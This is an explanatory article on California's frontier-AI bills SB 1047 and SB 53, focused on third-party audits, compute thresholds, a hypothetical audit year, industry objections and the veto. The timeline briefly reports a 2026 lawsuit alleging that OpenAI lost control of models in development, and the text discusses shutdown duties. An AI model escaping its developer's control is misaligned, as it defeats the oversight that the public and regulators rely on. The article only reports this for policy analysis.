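# From third-party audits to transparency in California's frontier AI law: SB 1047 and SB 53

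## What are SB 1047 and SB 53, and what does it mean to audit an AI developer?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models (SB is short for Senate Bill). Both respond to the worry that such a model could help someone kill many people or cause at least $500 million (SB 1047) or $1 billion (SB 53) in damage. Both place duties on the company that trains the model, but they differ most in who checks the company.

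SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law a year later and made California the first state with a statute specifically for frontier AI models. It relies on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the new law, lists the annual audit among the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 omits.

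### The people and the dates

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Both passed the two houses of the California legislature and went to Governor Newsom to sign or veto. The legislature can override a veto, but it did not override Newsom's veto of SB 1047 before the deadline in November 2024.

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their report. A California Assembly committee analysis called the result "much narrower than its predecessor". The working group's motto was "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, this means the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical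 expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

The Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, is the state's chief law officer. Under SB 1047, that office would have received redacted copies of every developer's safety plan and audit report, and could have asked for the full versions. Under SB 53, it can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also has developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. The largest developers also send Cal OES summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally.

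The main dates run as follows.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passes SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approves the amended text by 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the help of outside experts.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- June 2025: the governor's working group publishes its final report.
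- July 2025: Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill, with an audit duty that lawmakers take out again before passage.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessors of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.
- November 2026: Bonta sues OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of models in development and was late to disclose it.
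- 7 December 2026: legislators introduce a new set of AI bills, including one that would bring third-party auditors into major AI companies.

Several of these entries rest on short news reports. The entry on the 2026 auditor laws comes from StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), and the one on the lawsuit comes from Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The December auditor bill is the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

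### What counts as a frontier model

Informally, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer questions in biology and draft a contract. SB 53 defines the term more precisely, starting from "foundation model", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarized as a model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (roughly, individual additions and multiplications). Later fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, counts towards the total.

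SB 1047's definition of a large "computing cluster" helps show how much computing 10^26 operations is. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill from an online archive of AI legislation, sets the threshold for such a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so they would take longer.

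SB 1047 used the same 10^26 figure, but a "covered model" also had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no cost test and instead bases a developer's duties on its size. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, has heavier duties than a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold.

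Lawmakers care about danger, but the bills count computing operations partly because nobody can test what a model can do before it exists, while a company planning a training run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. This was important for SB 1047 because some of its duties began before training, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety plan. A high threshold also leaves most of the industry alone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 reaches about five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The threshold of 10^26 operations also had a precedent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

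Critics of this approach include Governor Newsom, who asked in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Others worry that companies will stop training just below the threshold to avoid the law. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better methods get more capability out of the same computing power. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

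These complaints are reasonable, but it's difficult to see what lawmakers could have used instead of compute, at least for duties that start early. Even the law Newsom signed in 2025 has the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he vetoed in 2024.

### Four ways to learn about a dangerous-capability test

People use the word "audit" for several different activities, which causes much of the confusion about these two bills. Broadly, a third-party audit is an examination by an outside body, against stated criteria, that ends in a signed report. What that body examines can vary widely.

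Suppose a developer has just finished training a frontier model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. SB 1047's "critical harms" included the creation or use of such a weapon resulting in mass casualties, and SB 53 counts expert-level help in making or releasing one as a catastrophic risk. The developer's safety plan prescribes a test of 200 questions, written by biologists, on the hard parts of making such a weapon. Under the plan, a model that gets more than 60 percent right needs extra safeguards before it goes on sale. The new model gets 48 percent. (The test and the numbers are invented, and real testing is messier.) An outsider, such as a legislator or someone who lives near the lab, wants to know whether to worry.

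The 48 percent comes from the developer's own evaluation. Company staff, or contractors working for them, put the questions to the model and score the answers. An outsider learns nothing from this alone, because the result stays inside the company. Even an outsider who saw the number would have trouble interpreting it. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will score low on a test like this whether or not it knows the answers, so the outsider would need to know whether the testers first found a way around the refusals. They would also need to know who chose the questions, how many attempts the model got and whether the testers used the version that customers will get.

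Public disclosure, SB 53's main instrument, means that the company publishes an account of what it did. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the report includes summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether third-party evaluators were involved. So our outsider could read that the company tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and that the result was under the company's limit.

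They would probably not see the questions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon is a very clear case for redaction. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

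At this point, an outsider has to rely on the company's word. That word carries some weight because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that scored 70 percent and published 48 would be breaking the law, but someone would have to find out, and they would be unlikely to do so from the published report.

In a compliance audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer did what the law and its own safety documents require, using records, internal controls and interviews. In the example, the auditor would pull the test logs and check that staff put all 200 questions to the version on sale, that the recorded score was 48 percent, and that the 60 percent rule was in place before anyone knew the result. The auditor might also interview the executive who is supposed to block a release, to see whether that person could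 do so in practice. The outsider then has either the auditor's signed statement that the company kept to its plan or a list of the places where it didn't.

The audit can miss flaws in the plan itself. If the 200 questions are too easy to dodge, or miss the parts of the work where a novice would most need help, a company can apply a poor test faithfully and still look fine in the audit. How far an auditor can object depends on whether the law sets a standard for the test or only requires the company to have a test.

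In an independent rerun, an outside body gets access to the model, asks it the same 200 questions and scores the answers itself. If the model scores 47 or 49 percent, the outside body can be fairly confident in the developer's number. If it scores 66 percent, somebody has made a mistake or been dishonest, and the model should not have gone on sale under the company's own rule. A rerun gives much better evidence about the result than an audit of the paperwork does, but hardly any about the rest of the company's conduct, such as whether the model's files are safe from thieves or whether managers will respect the 60 percent rule next time. It is also demanding, because the outside body needs the model, the sensitive questions and people qualified to judge the answers.

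Repeating a flawed test does not fix it, so some proposals go further. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports a bill in Congress, contrasts an audit of whether a lab kept its word with "an independent crash test of the products themselves". Under that bill, a federal body working with other agencies and outside experts, rather than the developer, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

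From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". The audit clause did not require the auditor to test the model. Elsewhere, the bill required developers to record their own tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, but it did not require anyone to do so.

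SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish redacted versions of both the safety plan and the auditor's report, so transparency was part of both bills, not just SB 53. Under either bill, an outsider would get the company's account of the biological weapons test. SB 1047 would have added an auditor's signed opinion on whether the company had followed the rules, while SB 53 provides for a penalty if the company lies.

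## What would SB 1047's auditor have had to do?

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), sets out the audit duty in about a page of section 22603, which also contains the developer's safety duties. The audit would have covered only that section, and not the bill's whistleblower protections or its rules for operators of large computing clusters, which are in other sections.

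### The clause step by step

The law firm Pillsbury noted that the duty to hire an auditor would have applied even to developers whose covered models could not cause critical harm. Developers would have determined for themselves whether they had a covered model, because the $100 million test used training costs "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that put its costs at $95 million would not have had to hire an auditor, so no auditor would have checked that figure.

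The clause only required the developer to "retain" an auditor each year from 1 January 2026, and it set no deadline for the report.

Audits had to be "consistent with best practices for auditors", though the bill named no standard. They also had to follow regulations from the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. The developer had to give the auditor any unredacted materials the audit required. This clearly covers documents such as safety plans and test logs, but the clause doesn't mention access to the model itself.

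The audit report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply
- any noncompliance the auditor identified, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real power
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

An overall pass or fail was not on the list.

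The developer could redact the published report and the Attorney General's copy only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The bill exempted the Attorney General's copy from public records requests. The developer had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The Attorney General could sue an auditor who did so, or who intentionally or recklessly broke the other audit rules. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the fine as $50,000 per violation, but the bill itself capped fines at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

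These provisions contain some drafting mistakes. The penalty for misrepresentation cites paragraph 6 of the audit clause, which is about publishing the report, but the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph 7. Read literally, the $50,000 cap applies only to first violations of the computing-cluster rules. The audit clause also cites the wrong part of the Government Code for the state's auditing regulations. A court could probably have worked out what lawmakers meant, since a knowing lie is also an intentional breach of the audit rules, but an auditor's lawyer could have used the mistakes to contest a penalty.

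Developers would have faced much larger fines, of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this limit answered worries about "premature enforcement".

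An auditor would have risked a fine for a reckless report even if the report hurt nobody, while a developer that never hired an auditor would mainly have risked a court order to hire one.

The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first auditing regulations, a year after audits were due to begin. The regulations were meant to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits, and had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that a new Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve them. The Board's nine seats would have included some for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, but none reserved for an auditor.

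### Which duties could the auditor check from records?

The bill made audits somewhat more practical by requiring a developer to write its safety and security protocol objectively and in enough detail that a third party could readily tell whether the company had followed it. An auditor can check a rule like "test the version that goes on sale" against the logs. The bill's own standards are often much harder to check, as the table shows.

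| Duty | What records, interviews or a demonstration can settle | What needs technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity before training | Whether the protections exist and staff use them | Whether they are strong enough for the risk, including from well-funded attackers |
| Full shutdown | Whether the developer can stop training and every copy it controls | Whether the shutdown is prompt enough, and what it would do to critical infrastructure |
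| Safety and security protocol | Whether it has the nine required parts, and whether staff follow it | Whether following it would amount to reasonable care |
| Risk assessment before use or release | Whether it came before release, and whether the developer kept the test results | Whether the tests could have caught the danger |
| Safeguards | Whether they were in place at release | Whether they work well enough |
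| Tracing harm to the model | Whether the developer has a method | How reliable the method is |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | When the release took place and who approved it | Whether the risk was unreasonable |
| Annual reviews, compliance statements and incident reports | Whether the developer met the deadlines | Whether an event raised the risk of critical harm enough to count as an incident |

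Most of the right-hand column depends on two legal phrases, "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". The second definition isn't much help to an auditor.

Both phrases are common in injury law. Courts usually apply them after someone has been hurt and both sides have presented evidence, but SB 1047's auditor would have had to apply them to a disaster that had not happened and might never happen.

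The bill listed four factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. An auditor could have used the same list, although the bill called the factors "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other developers would have been difficult, because an auditor would normally have seen only redacted versions of their protocols.

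A developer's protocol would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of changes that people make to a model after training, such as fine-tuning. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning by others with almost a third of the original computing power. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. If so little extra training can change a model, an auditor would have needed expertise to judge whether the developer had tested enough modified versions.

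The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that harm would still count if a model pieced together obscure virology papers into a method for making a weapon, even though the papers are public. To apply this exclusion to the biological weapons test, an auditor would have had to know how hard each answer was to find without the model.

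It's debatable whether the auditor had to answer these questions. The ban on release at unreasonable risk is one of the section's requirements, so an audit of compliance with the section should cover it. But the report only had to assess the developer's "steps to comply" and list any noncompliance the auditor "identified". A cautious auditor would probably have described the steps, listed any violations found in the records, and given no opinion on the risk.

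### How the clause changed between June and August 2024

Third-party auditing was optional in the version of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024. It proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would have run a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors. The committee made auditing compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

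The committee also removed an exemption for developers that certified before training that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. It added the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, which had gained the power to accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds.

A certificate required before release works much like a licence, even if a private auditor issues it. The committee nevertheless wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, the amended bill passed the committee on 18 June by 8 votes to 0.

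The certificate stayed in the bill for about two weeks. The bill cleared its next committee, Judiciary, by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July, and the version printed the next day replaced both the certificate and the accreditation scheme with an annual audit. The start date was still 1 January 2028.

After this change, an auditor could no longer delay a release by withholding a certificate. It would only have reported once a year on the developer's compliance. The Division would have issued guidance on how to audit. Each year, developers would have sent the Division their latest audit report and a certification of compliance signed under penalty of perjury. The Division would have reviewed the certifications and published a summary of its findings.

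In August, Wiener's next amendments removed the Division. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that they also removed the criminal penalties for perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for developers. Calvin wrote that the Division was removed because some stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments gave the Division's three most important jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They kept the Board and expanded it from five members to nine.

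The August amendments had mixed effects on audits. They made the state's rules for auditors binding, whereas the Division's guidance would have been voluntary, and they gave the public the right to read a redacted report. But they also removed the Division's annual review, and the final text did not require the Attorney General, or anyone else in state government, to read the audit reports.

The start date for audits also moved in August, to 1 January 2026. The new date is in the text of 22 August, and the California Legislature lists two amendments after the July version, on 19 and 22 August, so the change must have come in one of them.

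It is unclear why the start date for audits moved. Calvin described several changes to the audit rules but did not mention the date. The removal of the accreditation scheme, which would have taken time to set up, may be part of the reason, but it can't fully explain the change because the July version had already dropped accreditation and kept 2028. Lawmakers may also have wanted audits to start at the same time as the Board and the fines for harmful violations, both set for 1 January 2026, though this is only a guess.

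The move meant that auditors would have started work a year before the state's auditing regulations were due, instead of a year after.

### One developer's first audit year

Take the developer from the biological weapons example, with its 200 questions and 60 percent limit. Suppose SB 1047 had become law and the company spent $150 million on computing to train a new model in 2026. The company and events are invented, but the rules come from the bill.

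In January, a developer might have hired as its auditor a consulting firm that had helped write its safety and security protocol the year before. It would have been unclear whether the firm counted as independent. The bill required an "independent audit" by a "third-party auditor" but defined neither term, and the state's rules on independence would not have been due for another year.

The developer and its auditor must also decide which months the audit will cover, because the bill didn't specify a period. California's privacy rules are much more specific about cybersecurity audits. According to Data Protection Report, a legal blog, they set the twelve months under review and the due date, and they allow an internal auditor only if that person reports to the board or to a senior executive who is not responsible for cybersecurity. SB 1047 had no comparable rules, so the two companies settle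 on the calendar year in their contract.

Several duties apply before training, which is due to start in March. The auditor confirms that the protocol has its nine parts and that a redacted copy is on the company's website. It interviews the executive in charge of compliance. Then it asks engineers to demonstrate the shutdown procedure, and they stop a practice run in forty minutes. The bill required the ability to shut down "promptly" but didn't specify whether forty minutes would qualify.

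Cybersecurity is harder to assess. Even if the developer has sensible protections and the auditor's specialists fail to break in during a two-week trial, a foreign intelligence service with a year to try might succeed. The bill required protections "appropriate in light of the risks", including risks from sophisticated attackers, but did not specify how strong an attack they had to withstand.

In August, the developer tests its model, which gets 48 percent of the 200 questions right. The auditor checks the logs and finds that staff tested a version from before the last round of fine-tuning, although the protocol requires them to test the version that will go on sale. This is clear noncompliance, and the auditor needs no special expertise to see it. The developer then tests the right version, which gets 51 percent, still under the developer's limit.

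A biologist on the audit team then points out that the test questions skip a stage of the work where novices usually fail, so a low score is less reassuring than it looks. The bill required the developer to take "reasonable care" in testing for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't specify which questions to ask or what score would be too high. The auditor has to decide whether to call the weak test noncompliance or just recommend a better one, and it chooses to recommend. The biologist also wants to ask the model some extra questions, but the developer refuses, arguing that the bill entitles auditors to "unredacted materials" and that a model isn't a material. The auditor has no clear rule to cite in reply.

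The model goes on sale in September, and the auditor has to consider whether the release posed an unreasonable risk. The developer chose the 60 percent limit itself and the bill set no number, so the auditor can't rely on that limit to decide. The auditor writes that the developer followed its release procedure and says nothing more about the risk.

The developer has to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of the release, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior has to sign it. The auditor checks the date and the signature, and both meet these requirements.

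In October, an intruder uses a stolen password to get into a server that holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Nobody can tell whether the intruder copied them. The developer has 72 hours to report an AI safety incident, and unauthorized access to the weights counts as one if it "demonstrably increases" the risk of critical harm. The developer's lawyers decide that no increase in risk has been demonstrated, and they don't report the break-in. The auditor is uneasy, but the bill doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to demonstrate an increase.

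The auditor writes its report in early 2027, just as the state issues its first auditing regulations. It is also unclear whether those regulations apply to an audit of 2026. The report has to list any noncompliance the auditor identified, but the bill didn't establish how thoroughly the auditor had to look. This auditor read every log from the biological weapons test and a sample of the other logs. The lead auditor signs the report, which records the test on the wrong version, recommends new questions and describes the break-in.

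The developer publishes the report in May, since it has no deadline. It blacks out the biologist's comments on the missing questions, which is reasonable because an attacker could learn from them what the company doesn't test for. It also blacks out most of the page about the break-in, calling it a trade secret. The Attorney General receives the same redacted copy and could ask for the full one, but would first need some reason to suspect that the missing page matters. The next year's auditor could also object, because it has to check that the developer followed the limits on redaction. Calvin gave this check as one of the benefits of auditing.

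Testing the wrong version hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat, so for now the Attorney General can seek a court order against the developer but not a fine. The report would matter much more if the model later helped someone carry out an attack. A court would then consider, among other things, how closely the developer had followed its own protocol, and the signed report would be evidence that the developer had departed from it in August 2026. If the court found that a violation of the bill had caused the harm, the developer could owe a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages.

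## What were the objections to the audit, and did they decide the veto?

Opponents of SB 1047 wrote long letters in 2024, but few wrote much about auditors, partly because the bill left outside audits optional until 18 June. In April, the trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to vouch for a model's safety before training it, when nobody could yet know what the model could do. In a coalition letter in May, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) criticized the bill for missing small but malicious models and for defining "hazardous capability" too broadly. Most later critics also wrote about other things, even though the bill by then required audits.

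### What most opponents wrote about

Liability was one of the biggest complaints. A coalition of trade associations raised it in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a late-August appeal to Assembly members. They compared an AI developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever use the engine in a dangerous car.

Anthropic (2024), the company behind the Claude models, had discussed a similar comparison in a letter of 23 July. The company wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker for an attack a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so it should share some of the responsibility.

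Wiener thought liability was the real objection, even for people who claimed to be worried about something else. At the June hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary injury law. Under his bill, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. This slightly oversimplified the bill, which also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat.

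The shutdown duty worried people who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Alliance, a group of developers and users of open AI, argued that a developer has no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it (quoted in THE Journal, *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that hackers could exploit a "kill switch".

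Lawmakers had tried to fix the first problem in June by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. Andreessen Horowitz replied that this limit covered only "derivatives", not the original model. But the June text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer should have been outside the duty.

Other supporters of open models had broader worries. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) shared the bill's goals but asked Wiener to change it to avoid harming the open-source community. Meta, which released its Llama models for download, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The industry's case, as described in August by Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024),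 was mainly about open source and startups.

Anthropic's objections focused on "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish a developer for a poor safety plan before any harm occurs. It wanted the state to step in early only if a company had no plan, didn't follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, companies would write their own plans and face liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic sent lawmakers a long list of proposed changes, from incident deadlines to the rules on deleting model weights, but the list didn't mention the audit, although the bill had included an annual audit requirement since early July.

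OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It didn't discuss the audit either. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

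Academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, publicized letters from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the latest amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

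The last major appeal came on 6 September, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a dozen other groups asked Newsom for a veto. They objected to liability, the shutdown duty, customer checks by cloud providers, vague wording and the computing threshold. They left out the audit, even though lawmakers had just brought its start date forward from 2028 to 2026. Groups very worried about audits would probably have complained about losing two years to prepare.

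### No settled standards

Andreessen Horowitz made the most direct attack on the audit in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. The firm argued that a "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety" would make audits difficult for both auditors and companies. Meta had made a broader version of this complaint in June, when it accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

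Anthropic gave some evidence for this from its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months writing the company's safety plan, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. The company called such plans "wet clay" and asked lawmakers to expect less precise and less reproducible test procedures. Auditors would have had more difficulty checking whether staff followed a procedure that the company was still working out.

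The bill's supporters replied that companies had already promised to do this kind of testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, "as well as procedures these developers already claim to implement". Wiener told the hearing that companies had just gone to Seoul and agreed to run safety evaluations on their largest models. At that international summit, in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish safety frameworks. Leading labs had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including testing by outside experts before release. OpenAI cited those commitments approvingly in its letter against the bill.

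After all this, a company could not easily argue that safety testing was impossible. Wiener also thought voluntary promises were too weak to rely on, because nobody could know who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

But promising to test a model, or even to let outsiders test it, is different from promising to let an auditor judge whether the company has met its legal duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no position on the bill. Its policy director, Chris Painter, told the hearing that there were "still a lot of ways to do the tests". Without a settled standard, an auditor could have checked whether a company followed its own plan, but not whether it had chosen the right tests. The critics were right on this point, and the supporters' reply didn't fully answer them.

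### Too few qualified auditors

This objection barely appears in the 2024 letters. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, made it most bluntly a year later, in opposing AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. It called the third-party AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and predicted a windfall for a handful of firms. TechNet had also signed the September 2024 request for a veto of SB 1047, but that request did not include this objection.

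In 2024, people worried more about whether the state could find experts. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how the proposed Frontier Model Division would hire them, since she knew from her cybersecurity work how hard such people are to recruit. Wiener answered that the state had to be willing to pay the necessary salaries and that the Division's tasks were "quite doable". OpenAI later warned that states would compete with the federal government for "scarce talent".

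Private auditors would have needed many of the same people. The August amendments also cut two years of preparation time, so the objection applied more strongly to the bill that reached Newsom than to the version the committee had approved.

### Trade secrets and security

Andreessen Horowitz warned that audit reports could contain highly confidential information and that the bill did nothing to protect it. The firm argued that a competitor or a criminal could obtain a report simply by requesting it under the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law.

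Most of the firm's objection no longer applied by the time the bill reached Newsom, because the final text included redaction rules and an exemption from public records requests.

Redacting the published report would not have prevented someone from stealing the auditor's unredacted copy. TechNet argued in its 2025 letter that compulsory audits could give competitors, "if not foreign adversaries", access to sensitive information. Companies already trust financial auditors with confidential records, but a leaked list of the hardest steps in making a weapon could do much more damage than leaked accounts.

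### Cost

Andreessen Horowitz said the bill's oversight might look simple to a large company but would be "substantial and burdensome" for a startup. Supporters answered that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few startups would need an auditor.

The firm replied that some startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, and that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. It also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning.

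The last of these was a mistake, because that threshold applied to computing spent on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, while the firm was counting the computing used to train models from scratch. Raising $100 million is also different from spending it on the computing for one model. The point about growth was better, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the most advanced models then used roughly a tenth of the bill's 10^26 threshold. If that computing grew 4.1 times a year, they would pass the threshold in about 20 months. The $100 million test would still have exempted models that cost less to train.

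Painter estimated at the hearing that safety testing took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this would be at most a few percent of the training cost. His estimate did not include an audit, which would have been an extra expense that nobody at the hearing estimated.

The best evidence on affordability comes from Anthropic, which expected to pay for compliance itself. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

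### Vague duties and second-guessing

The same letter contains the most careful criticism of the audit clause. Anthropic had wanted to stop the state from dictating safety practices before any harm occurred. The August amendments mostly did this, but the company thought the state could regain that power through the auditor.

The state could only offer guidance on developers' safety plans, but its rules for auditors would be binding, and auditors would have to judge whether developers had taken "reasonable care". If the state told auditors to look for a particular biological weapons test, developers would still be free to leave it out of their plans, but many would probably run it because an auditor might mark them down for leaving it out.

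Anthropic also worried that the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance with any part of the bill before harm had occurred. The company listed this as a separate concern, but it is related to the audit, because an auditor's finding that a test was inadequate would be useful evidence in such a case.

Under SB 1047, developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, and fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic's best guess was that this arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement. It wrote that the state's rules could produce clear standards and "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if done well, but could draw audits away from the most important safety questions if done badly.

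The company concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain. It listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-changing field. It objected to auditing compliance with open-ended duties under rules that nobody had written yet, but not to auditing in general.

This objection is more serious than cost because it follows from the bill's wording. Lawmakers could have addressed it by limiting the audit to whether a developer had followed its published plan, but a developer with a weak plan could then have passed.

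### What Newsom wrote

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and explained why in a message of about three pages. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law focused on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and flexible enough to keep up with them.

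Newsom agreed with Wiener on many points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected a central part of OpenAI's case, the idea that the state had no role in national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

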